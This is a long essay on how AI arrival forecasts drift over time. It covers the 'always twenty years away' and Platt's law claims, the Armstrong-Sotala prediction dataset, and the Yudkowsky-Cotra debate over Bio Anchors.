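Prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities, have the same problem with questions of the form "Will this happen by this date?". *ForesightFlow* (2026) points out that without informative news, the probability cannot rise until the event occurs, when the price jumps to 1. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) examined 88 such contracts on Polymarket for events that did occur. Before the event, the typical price had moved away from the correct answer, falling by 42% of the gap between its opening value and 1. A contract that opened at 0.50 would have fallen to 0.29.

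Traders may have been wrong about these events, or they may just have been lowering the price as the deadline approached. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* tries to separate these two explanations and derives the correct conditional formula, but the baseline it uses omits the division by 1 − F(t), so its split between them is unreliable. In the 2040 example, the same omission would give a baseline of 16.4% instead of 20.6%, and a forecaster who had learnt nothing would appear to have become four points more confident.

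### Fixed-event and fixed-horizon forecasts

Economists have long distinguished forecasts of a fixed event from forecasts at a fixed horizon. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) describes a survey of each kind. Every month for two years, the bank Merrill Lynch asked fund managers to forecast UK inflation in the same December, so the horizon shrank with each survey. The polling company Gallup asked each month about inflation twelve months ahead, so the target date moved forward with each survey.

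The chance of AGI by 2040 is a fixed-event forecast, and the chance within 20 years is a fixed-horizon one. However, Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, use "Fixed Horizon" for repeated forecasts of the same event. The European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters collects both kinds of forecast, according to *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024).

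Economists can use fixed-event forecasts to test whether forecasters use new information promptly. The error in today's forecast equals the sum of all later revisions, since the last revision brings the forecast to the actual outcome. If past revisions could predict the next one, the forecaster should have made that change already. Bakhshi and colleagues therefore say that a good series of forecasts should be "spiky". A smooth path suggests that the forecaster is taking in news too slowly.

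Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls this property weak efficiency. In 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, he found that revisions were positively correlated, so each tended to be in the same direction as the one before. In the Merrill Lynch survey, Bakhshi and colleagues found that fund managers' inflation forecasts were systematically too high for six of the seven dates, but the more robust tests gave no significant evidence that their revisions were predictable.

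A good forecaster would fail this test if it were applied directly to AI timelines. An inflation figure is published on schedule whatever its value, but a sound AI timeline drifts predictably for as long as the forecasted AI has not arrived, as the previous section explained. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* makes the same point about beliefs on whether anyone will solve AI alignment.

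The remedy is to test the genuine updates instead of the raw revisions. This test is exact for fixed-year probabilities. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, the differences between each new probability and its baseline should average zero over the years without an arrival, and earlier differences shouldn't predict later ones. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses probabilities of this type, the chance that an outcome will cross a set threshold, to check whether forecasts evolve as they should. The test is only approximate for medians, which don't have the martingale property.

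A forecaster whose genuine updates all point towards earlier arrival may be reacting slowly to evidence, or may have seen several real surprises in the same direction. It is hard to tell which from a single event. Bakhshi and colleagues warn that one shock just before the outcome can leave every forecast for that date wrong in the same direction, even if everyone forecast rationally. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, makes the test of rationality more powerful by pooling forecasts of several events. AGI is one event and hasn't happened, but a forecaster who gives dates for many smaller AI milestones would leave a record that analysts could pool.

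### Promised dates against reporting dates

Delayed engineering projects produce the same kind of series, with a new completion date at each announcement. In 2018, the xkcd comic *JWST Delays* charted the planned launch dates of the James Webb Space Telescope. According to data collected in Explain xkcd's *2014*, a page about the comic, the 1997 plan was to launch in 2007, and by mid-2018 the planned launch was in 2021. The launch date had moved 14 years in about 21 years, a slope of about two thirds.

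The comic extends this trend to the point where the planned date equals the current date. If the trend has slope s, the R years remaining shrink by 1 − s years each year, so the two lines meet after R/(1 − s) years, as on the chart described in the first section.

In 1997 the planned launch was ten years away. Dividing 10 by one third gives 30 years, so the lines meet in 2027, close to the comic's "late 2026", which comes from a line fitted to all the points.

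The wait grows quickly as the slope approaches 1. For a project thirty years away, a slope of 0.2 gives a wait of 37.5 years, and a slope of 0.9 gives 300. At a slope of 1 the lines never meet, and above 1 they move apart.

The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, about five years before the projected date, because the slope didn't stay at two thirds. Physics World's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope delayed yet again to 2021* reported that the planned launch slipped during 2018 from 2019 to May 2020 and then to 2021. Over the next three and a half years it slipped by only nine months. A commenter quoted in NASA Watch's *Two Ways of Looking at Webb Space Telescope Delays* recalled a similar chart for the Hubble telescope. A straight line on that chart gave a launch much later than advertised, and a curve fitted to the same points never reached zero, though Hubble did launch.

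A deeper problem with applying the projection to AI timelines is that, until the milestone arrives, the median of a sound forecast always lies in the future, so drift alone can never bring it to the present. The rising-hazard forecaster's median moves from 2050 to 2051.6 during the 2020s. At that slope of 0.16, the current date would reach the median in about 2056. But the slope increases over time, and if 2056 came with no arrival and no other news, this forecaster would give a median of 2067. For the constant-hazard forecaster, the projection gives "never", although the milestone has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year. R/(1 − s) therefore measures how long the current date would take to reach the median if the forecaster kept revising at the same rate, not how long AI will take to arrive.

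### Missing percentiles and changed questions

The correction requires the whole earlier distribution, but most forecasters publish only a few points on it. The Astral Codex Ten forecast described earlier gives three, with a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If 2027 ends without AGI, the new median is the date by which the original forecast reached 62.5%, which could be anywhere between 2034 and 2045. A straight line between those two points puts it in 2039 or 2040, but other curves through the same points would put it years earlier or later. If the author then gave a median of 2039, readers couldn't tell from the published numbers whether new information had moved the forecast earlier or later.

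A single probability constrains the median even less. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040. AI Futures Project reconstructs his median from that figure and suggests that it "maybe means something like 2070". The three hazard curves, fitted to the same figure, give medians of about 2049, 2061 and 2069. In early 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of HLMI by 2040. Comparing the two probabilities depends much less on the choice of curve. After two years without an arrival, the baseline for 2040 is between 27% and 30% on all three curves, so the update is a rise of 10 to 13 points.

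However, some of that rise may come from the wording, since the 2018 and 2020 forecasts name different milestones. The Merrill Lynch survey had a similar break in 1998, when it switched from one UK inflation index to another. Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can move AI timelines by 10 to 15 years even when the milestone's definition stays the same. That shift is larger than the eight-year update in the constant-hazard example, and correcting for elapsed time does not remove it.

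A change in who answers can have the same effect. Suppose half of a panel always says 2040 and the other half always says 2060, for an average of 2050. If the second half doesn't reply to the next survey, the average moves ten years earlier although nobody has revised a date. The correction would count this shift as new information, and with any expected drift the estimated update would be more than ten years.

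Economists can reduce this problem because they have long records of individual answers. The European Central Bank's survey gets about 50 responses a quarter from a panel of more than 100, and forecasters join and leave. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023) drops forecasters who often fail to respond, which leaves 14, and fills in their occasional gaps. Changes in this group's forecasts come mostly from forecasters changing their minds, but 14 regular respondents may not represent the whole panel.

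## The claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away

Sceptics often say that human-level AI has been twenty years away for as long as people have tried to predict it. Platt's law is the same claim with thirty years. More precisely, the sceptics claim that predicted arrival dates, plotted against forecast dates, have a slope of 1 and always lie about twenty years ahead.

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom writes that in the 1940s people often expected machines with human-level general intelligence in about twenty years. He adds that the expected date has since been "receding at a rate of one year per year", and that futurists still often put such machines a couple of decades away.

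The claim is false if the forecast distance to human-level AI has grown or shrunk over the decades, or if it has stayed constant at some other number, such as forty years. Bostrom's remark compares the 1940s with 2014, and a slope of 1 between those two points doesn't show what forecasters said in between. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) used a chart of individual predictions and surveys. Judging by eye, he thought the median forecast had moved out by about one year per calendar year, but he put the distance only somewhere between 10 and 50 years.

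### Why two decades might suit a forecaster

Bostrom calls two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change" because it is close enough to attract attention but far enough away that a string of breakthroughs nobody can yet describe might happen by then. Shorter forecasts are easier to check against the present, since most technologies that will matter in five or ten years are already in limited use, and those that will reshape the world in under fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. Twenty years may also be about as long as a forecaster has left in their career, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong.

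Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the same point with a joke in his conference talk *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). He showed the audience a prediction that AGI would arrive in 15 to 25 years and asked them to guess who had made it. Various people had made it that year, and others had made it in many earlier years, going back well over 25 years.

Muehlhauser offers an explanation that doesn't involve self-interest. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may guess 10 to 50 years. Less than 10 seems too soon without a clear path to it, and more than 50 seems overconfident when they can't name a specific obstacle.

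Explanations like these are easy to fit to whatever number of years people give, as one commenter warned on *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book. Another commenter there compared AI forecasters with bank economists, who also want attention and a defensible position, and whose long-term forecasts hardly anyone checks. Those forecasts usually look about five years ahead, so the same incentives can evidently produce forecasts of very different lengths.

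A forecaster who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, would honestly report a constant number of years remaining, so a slope of 1 would not prove that anyone was careless. Bostrom thinks the pioneers underestimated the technical difficulties, but he leaves open how large they are and doesn't conclude that AI is impossible.

### The early predictions

In a 2016 follow-up to his review, Muehlhauser tracked down many early forecasts and read them in context. Most of the rows below come from that work.

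| Stated in | Forecaster | Milestone | Arrival date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | I. J. Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1979 (range 1972–1989) | 20 (13–30) |
| 1960 or 1965 | Herbert Simon | Machines able to do any work a man can do | By 1980 or 1985 | Up to 20 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" | Probably by 2000 | Up to 35 |
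| 1970 | Marvin Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | The general intelligence of an average human | 1973–1978 | 3–8 |
| 1970 | Minsky's colleagues, as quoted in *Life* | The same | 1985 | 15 |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" | 1994, give or take 10 | 24 (14–34) |

People most often quote a line by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. It fits the twenty-year claim exactly, but its date and meaning are uncertain. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, while *Timeline of AI timelines* lists it with an arrival date of 1985, which implies 1965. In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. He may have meant that machines would be technically able to do this work without being the cheaper choice, which would fall short of HLMI as AI Impacts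 defines it.

The Minsky quotation doesn't fit the claim, because three to eight years is much less than twenty. It may not be genuine either. Minsky, another founder of the field, denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher interviewed for the article said many of its direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", which is closer to twenty years.

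The forecasts of I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking, fit the claim best. His central estimates were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. Between 1959 and 1970 his predicted date moved 15 years later, a slope of about 1.4 years per calendar year, although he described the milestone differently each time.

Forecasts from the 1960s therefore do cluster loosely around twenty years, but the claim is harder to support for the years that followed. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier optimism had visibly failed. In 1977, John McCarthy, who had organised the conference that founded the field, said that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", a range too wide to fit to any trend line. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial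 programs for narrow tasks.

### Michie's poll of 1972

A better check on the period is a 1973 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature*, reports the poll. Respondents estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years, and 42% for more than 50.

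In 1972, almost three quarters of respondents expected to wait longer than twenty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, takes the median answer to be fifty years, or 2022, and concludes that researchers didn't say "twenty years" every year after the field began.

The poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some people who chose 50 may have meant 35, as Grace acknowledges. If the answers in that band were spread evenly, the median would be about 42 years. Both figures are longer than the 30 to 40 years that Grace gives as typical of later surveys. If those surveys came roughly 40 years after Michie's, the slope is between 0.5 and 0.75 starting from 50 years, and between 0.7 and 0.95 starting from 42. In both cases the arrival date moved later, but more slowly than time passed.

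These slopes come from comparing different groups who answered different questions, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the original article gives little detail about the poll's method. But with 63 answers to the question, the poll is stronger evidence than the handful of individual predictions that survive from the same period.

### Ninety-five predictions

The main statistical evidence for the claim comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the paper behind Armstrong's talk. It uses a literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI.

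Few of the 95 stated a median, so Armstrong went through them and reduced each to a single date:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's answer.
- For a date attached to something slightly below or above human level, he used the date unchanged, since the list held about as many of one kind as the other.

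Phrases such as "within thirty years" needed a judgement call because they can describe either a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method can place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how many years ahead each prediction placed the arrival of AI. The most common range was 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%), or 36% of the total. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of predicting better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

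They had expected poor results because research on expert judgement finds that experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and AI forecasters get almost no feedback. The predictions also varied widely. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports a standard deviation of 26 years, even after excluding dates beyond 2100. Armstrong advised widening the uncertainty in both directions, and his own 80% range in 2012 was about 5 to 100 years.

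The 2012 paper calls the peak among experts "weak evidence" that they prefer to place human-level AI at this distance. By 2014, the same data were being described as evidence of "a strong tendency". Nearly two thirds of the predictions lay outside the range, so "always" overstates what Armstrong and Sotala found.

### Experts and non-experts

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. One of the eight columns describing how a person had arrived at a prediction was headed "expert authority", and 62 entries carried that label, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

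The "non-experts" therefore included experts who had given reasons for their forecasts. Some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not on another. Grace estimates that repeated entries of this kind make up a little over 10% of the data.

In reply, Armstrong redid the analysis with four groups that AI Impacts had defined by field of work. The first two columns of figures below are his. The last two come from AI Impacts' edited version of the dataset, which excludes duplicates and survey results and contains 65 predictions.

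| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median arrival date, stated before 2000 | Median arrival date, stated since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | – | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 1988 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2036 | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2024 | 2042 |

Since 2000, the median AGI researcher has named a date 18 years earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. Armstrong stressed how sparse the data were, but argued that every group of forecasters except "others" still clearly favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

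It is doubtful that AI researchers outside AGI favor predictions 10 to 25 years ahead. The constant-hazard curve has no preferred distance, but with a median of 30 years, the median in AI Impacts' data, it puts 23% of predictions in that range, close to the 27% in the table. The dataset includes only 23 such researchers, so the difference is about one person. The preference is much clearer among AGI researchers and futurists, who have more reason to think about AGI and perhaps to expect it soon.

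### The failed predictions

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a different flaw in Armstrong and Sotala's argument from failed predictions. A prediction can have failed by 2012 only if someone made it early or predicted that AI was a short time away. Failed predictions should therefore put AI fewer years away than the rest do, even if forecasters have never changed their habits.

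In a hypothetical example modelled on one from AI Impacts, three people make predictions in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000. One predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and the third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed, including all three 10-year predictions, two of the 20-year predictions and one of the 30-year predictions. The 10-year predictions make up a third of the total but half of the failures.

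Now suppose a new round in 2010 gives the whole set the same 3 : 2 : 1 ratio as the failed predictions. The round would need at least six 10-year predictions and three 20-year predictions, with no 30-year ones in the smallest case. A close match between failed predictions and all predictions would therefore mean that recent forecasters behave differently from earlier ones, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

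AI Impacts adds that the distortion would be small if typical distances were much shorter than the time between predictions. But in this dataset both are about twenty years.

### A common distance or a constant one

Even if the peak at 16 to 25 years is real, it doesn't establish a slope of 1. A histogram of years remaining pools sixty years of predictions and omits when each was made. It can show which number of years was most common, but not whether that number changed over time.

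Suppose ten forecasters all name 2030, with one writing in 1970, one in 1990 and eight between 2005 and 2012. Their predictions are 60 years away, 40 years away and, for the other eight, 18 to 25 years away, so 80% of the histogram falls between 16 and 25 years. The slope of arrival date against prediction year is 0 because all ten name the same date. The real data are similar. Most of the predictions date from the last decade or two before the analysis, and the median date Armstrong extracted from them was 2030.

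Testing the claim requires plotting predicted arrival dates against the dates the predictions were made. Armstrong and Sotala drew this chart to show how widely the predictions disagreed, but they reported no slope. Armstrong's blog post on the data, *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?* (2012), says that modern predictors put human-level AI about as many years away as their predecessors did, apart from some very long forecasts that appear only from the 1990s.

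AI Impacts tested this more directly and found a correlation of 0.13 between the date of a prediction and the years remaining. With a slope of 1, the correlation would be about zero, because the years remaining wouldn't depend on the date of the prediction. It would be −1 if everyone had named the same arrival date. The result is much closer to what a slope of 1 would produce, but AI Impacts warns that it is weak evidence about long-run trends because so many of the predictions are recent. Extreme values can also distort a correlation, and the collected predictions include one made in 2012 for the year 3012.

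AI Impacts also compared predictions made before 2000 with those made since. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two sets, a gap that could easily arise by chance. However, the six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which had a probability of one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%, of happening by chance. Michie's respondents, a far larger group, were not as optimistic.

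The same comparison looks very different when stated as arrival dates. The overall median moved from 2024 for forecasts made before 2000 to 2042 for later ones, but the groups in the table differed. The futurists' median went from 2031 to 2030, a slope of about 0. The median for AI researchers outside AGI moved 63 years, from 1988 to 2051. The collection covers little more than sixty years, so their slope must have been about 1 or higher. Each group's median is based on six to sixteen people, but the differences are a reason not to infer a single slope from the pooled data.

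A commenter on Armstrong's post found a similar mixture by adding diagonal lines to his chart, each marking a single arrival date. The early predictions seemed to gather around the year 2000. After a gap from about 1978 to 1994, a new cluster appeared with dates from 2015 onwards. If everyone writing from 1950 to 1978 had predicted 2000, and everyone writing from 1994 to 2012 had predicted 2035, the slope within each group would be 0. A line joining the two groups would still have a slope of about 0.9, because the predicted date rises 35 years between midpoints 39 years apart.

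That reading is only one person's impression of a scatter plot, but it fits what Muehlhauser found about the forecasters. About 70% of the individual forecasts he examined came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. New people joining the debate may explain more of the date's apparent retreat than forecasters postponing their predictions.

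### The Maes-Garreau law

Another popular theory ties the forecast to the forecaster's own lifespan. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. He named this the Maes-Garreau law after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau, who had influenced him. Under this law, the predicted arrival date minus the year in which the forecaster can expect to die should be close to zero.

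If the law held, a forecaster's arrival date would stay almost fixed as they aged. Someone with a life expectancy of 80 would say at age 30 that AI was 50 years away, and at age 60 that it was 20 years away. But if the average age of forecasters stayed the same, each generation would name a later date than the last, and the group would have a slope of 1.

Armstrong and Sotala found 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan. Only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. An earlier version of the test, in Armstrong's post, included 37 predictions, 6 of which (16%) fell within that range. Sotala also checked how many people expected AI within their lifetime, assuming that everyone would live to 80. Counting only each person's first prediction, he found that 19 did and 27 did not.

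Under the law, older forecasters should predict fewer years remaining, but AI Impacts found practically no correlation (−0.017) between age and years remaining in the edited data. Minsky seems to have been unusual in saying, in 1961 at age 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

### Who publishes a date

All these analyses depend on who chose to predict publicly. People who expect AI in 200 years seldom write about it, and nobody forecasts a date that has already passed. Public predictions therefore mostly fall within a window that starts at the present and moves forward with it.

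Over a long enough period, that window forces the slope towards 1. If people only publish forecasts between 10 and 50 years ahead, the range Muehlhauser suggests, the average distance can change by at most 40 years in either direction. Over 60 years, the average arrival date must then move later by between 20 and 100 years, which puts the slope between 0.33 and 1.67, whatever the forecasters believe. Over 200 years, the slope must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. A slope near 1 across many decades is weak evidence about how individuals reason, because almost any record of published dates for something that hasn't happened would have one.

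The range of forecasts that get recorded can also change. Armstrong's post notes that in the early decades many people were willing to call AI impossible, which gave no date to record. More recently, sceptics have tended to say "in a century or two" instead. This adds forecasts with many years remaining to the later data, even if scepticism is no stronger than before.

Surveys reduce the problem by asking people who might not have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups. The surveys tended to give dates roughly a decade later, though individual results ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* adds that experts probably underestimate the time remaining by decades, because optimists are more likely to enter the field. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* points out that part of the gap between AGI researchers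 and others could instead reflect the AGI researchers' better knowledge.

Public statements about AI timelines can leave out the views of a large majority. In a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference marking fifty years of AI research, 82% of respondents expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years or never arrive.

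## The dispute over a thirty-year forecast made in 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a median arrival date of 2052 for transformative AI. A critic can object that this was about thirty years away, and that people have said thirty years before. A defender can reply that Cotra named a date, and that earlier forecasters mostly named different ones. Both descriptions are accurate. A single forecast can't show how the arrival date or the years remaining change over time, so the dispute depends on what the same method would have given in other years.

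### How the report reached a date

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, compares the computing power needed to train transformative AI with the computing power someone could afford each year. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten explains the steps in *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022). The report estimates the amount needed from six comparisons, called "anchors". The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations. The highest is all the computation in the evolution of animals, about 10^41, and the middle estimates are around 10^33. The affordable amount grows as chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. For each anchor, transformative AI arrives when the affordable amount reaches the amount needed. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and, as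 Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, reserved 10% for the chance that all of them are far too low. Her forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Platt's law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of advanced AI, attacked the report in December 2021. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is a long dialogue, mostly about the report's method, between himself and imagined opponents, including one called OpenPhil. The arrival date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can read the amount of existing computing power off a graph, but Yudkowsky argues that they know almost nothing about how much a given level of knowledge requires. He thinks brains and AI systems use computation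 so differently that a figure taken from biology is useless for estimating what an AI will need.

Yudkowsky also has a shorter objection, about how far away the report puts AGI. His character asks whether it is about thirty years. The OpenPhil character admits to a median of 2050 (rounded from 2052), and Yudkowsky's character cites a law he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. Yudkowsky expects that two years before AI ends the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate of thirty years, and that it will be just as uninformative.

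Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and computer scientist, had already cited Platt's law in a 1993 speech at NASA. The speech's abstract predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and Yudkowsky suspects that Vinge chose the number as a joke about the law. In the body of the speech, Vinge estimated more carefully, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

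Platt's law fits poorly with Yudkowsky's own forecast. If the expected date keeps receding, past forecasters named dates that were too early, which if anything suggests that 2050 is too early as well. Yudkowsky thinks 2050 is too late, so, as Alexander points out, he has to argue that the report is wrong in the opposite direction from its predecessors. He can consistently hold both views only if he uses the law to show that "thirty years" carries no information, and bases his earlier date on other grounds.

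### The defence from a fixed date

Yudkowsky gives his imagined opponent a good answer. A valid method might point to 2050 in whatever year someone tried it, and Open Philanthropy might just happen to have written it up in 2020. The character adds that the report tries to show this, because the same methodology, "evaluated in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050". If so, the method has a slope of 0, and its agreement with Platt's law in 2020 is a coincidence. It would not have agreed in 2000, when 2050 was fifty years away.

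Those are Yudkowsky's words, and they aren't evidence of what Cotra showed. The real Open Philanthropy didn't adopt that defence. Its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, quoted the character's speech in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* but stopped before the sentence about earlier years. He added that he and Cotra wouldn't have been making similar estimates if they had been talking to a forecaster in 1990, because people didn't yet have enough information for that to make much sense. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary of the method, he contrasted it with climate modelling and said that it "doesn't have much history".

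### Rerunning the method

Rerunning the method with only the inputs people had in 2000, and then with those they had in 2010, would settle the dispute. If both runs give about 2050, the arrival date is fixed and Platt's law doesn't describe this method. If they give about 2030 and 2040, the number of years remaining is fixed and Yudkowsky's suspicion looks much better founded.

The restriction on inputs matters because of how the method works. Suppose that the requirement is G orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above what developers can afford today, and that the affordable amount, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by g orders of magnitude a year. Then

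D = t + G/g

where t is the date of the forecast and D the arrival date, as before. Each year that passes adds 1 to t and takes g off the gap, so G/g falls by 1 and D stays where it is. Anyone who applies the 2020 estimates of the requirement and the growth rate to an earlier year will therefore get the 2020 date back, even if both estimates are badly wrong.

The next table illustrates this with invented round numbers: a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in 2020 and growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

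| Year of the run | Gap, using the 2020 requirement | Arrival date | Gap needed to give "thirty years" | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 2050 | 12 | 2030 |
| 2010 | 16 | 2050 | 12 | 2040 |
| 2020 | 12 | 2050 | 12 | 2050 |

With the same growth rate, the method would give thirty years every time only if forecasters raised their estimate of the requirement by four orders of magnitude every decade, just enough to cancel the growth in computing power. They might do so because they keep finding the problem harder than they thought, or because they choose inputs that give a comfortable answer.

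Even a sound method would show some drift toward later dates as computing power passes the lower anchors and no transformative AI appears. If transformative AI has not appeared by 2031 and there is no other news, Cotra's new median would be the date by which her original forecast reached 55%. Linear interpolation between her figures for 2052 and 2100 gives a date of about 2060, so her median would move eight years later over eleven years. A rerun with a slope of 0.3 or 0.5 would therefore not show that anyone was following Platt's law.

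The harder problem is hindsight, because whoever does the rerun must decide what requirement a reasonable person would have used in 2000 while already knowing what happened. Yudkowsky makes this complaint about backward tests in general, since a person looking back can choose among many trends that nobody singled out at the time. Using an estimate published at the time avoids the problem.

### Moravec's projection

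The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that strong AI would arrive around 2010. He estimated, from what biologists knew about the retina, that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He plotted the growth of computing power and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by then.

The hardware arrived slightly early, in 2008 by Yudkowsky's account. Moravec's brain estimate also holds up fairly well. Cotra used 10^15 operations a second for the brain, and Alexander estimates that the difference between her figure and Moravec's would have delayed Moravec's date by only a few years. Moravec's mistake was to assume that a computer as powerful as a brain is enough. Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it, and his forecast didn't account for training.

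Moravec's projection is the closest thing to a genuine early use of the method. The projected date moved from 2010 in 1988 to 2052 in 2020, a shift of 42 years over 32 years, for a slope of 1.3. Karnofsky gives Moravec's prediction as 2010 to 2020. Using the end of that range, the slope is exactly 1, with 32 years remaining in both 1988 and 2020.

The movement came from a rise in the estimated computing requirement, as a rough conversion shows. Moravec's machine would perform about 3 × 10^20 operations in a year. Cotra's middle estimate for training is 10^33, or twelve and a half orders of magnitude more. Over the 32 years between the two forecasts, the requirement rose by an average of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the same rate that keeps the distance constant in the table above. The conversion is loose, because Moravec estimated a speed rather than a total, and the choice of one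 year is arbitrary. But the requirement clearly rose, and it did so because researchers had learnt how they would actually build such systems, not because forecasters wanted to say "thirty years".

Alexander lists two more forecasts alongside these.

| Forecaster | Made in | Arrival date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
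| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | 2052 | 32 |

Vinge and Kurzweil made their forecasts eight years apart but named the same year, which gives a slope of 0. The first and last rows give a slope of 1.3. With four people and four slightly different milestones, someone who chooses which pair to compare can get almost any slope.

### The replies

Karnofsky thought that Yudkowsky had exaggerated both the precision of Platt's law and how well the report fitted it. Karnofsky's own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had used the same analysis and got fifteen years or less. This spread among careful users shows that the framework doesn't force a thirty-year forecast, but also that it leaves a lot to their judgement.

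He was more willing to discuss a milder complaint, that the report fell in the same "few decades" range as forecasts had for a long time. He answered that this has been a good range to be in. With his own median of about 2060, he found Moravec's prediction impressive for its time, and he thought it would look even better if Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner. This defense works only up to a point, because the true arrival date doesn't move and "thirty years" can therefore be right only once. If AI comes in 2030, the right answer in 1988 was 42 years and Moravec was 20 years too early. Arrival in 2060 would make the right answer 72 years, and "a few decades" would have been a poor guide.

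Others looked at the record of past predictions, the kind of evidence Armstrong and Sotala had used. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the dialogue, drew the line for Platt's law on a chart by AI Impacts and judged that the law held up well enough for a half-joking claim. Karnofsky objected that a real trend line wouldn't lie close to it. Barnett then fitted one by ordinary least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total squared error, and agreed with Karnofsky. Based on that line, a forecast made in 2020 would put AI's arrival more than thirty years away.

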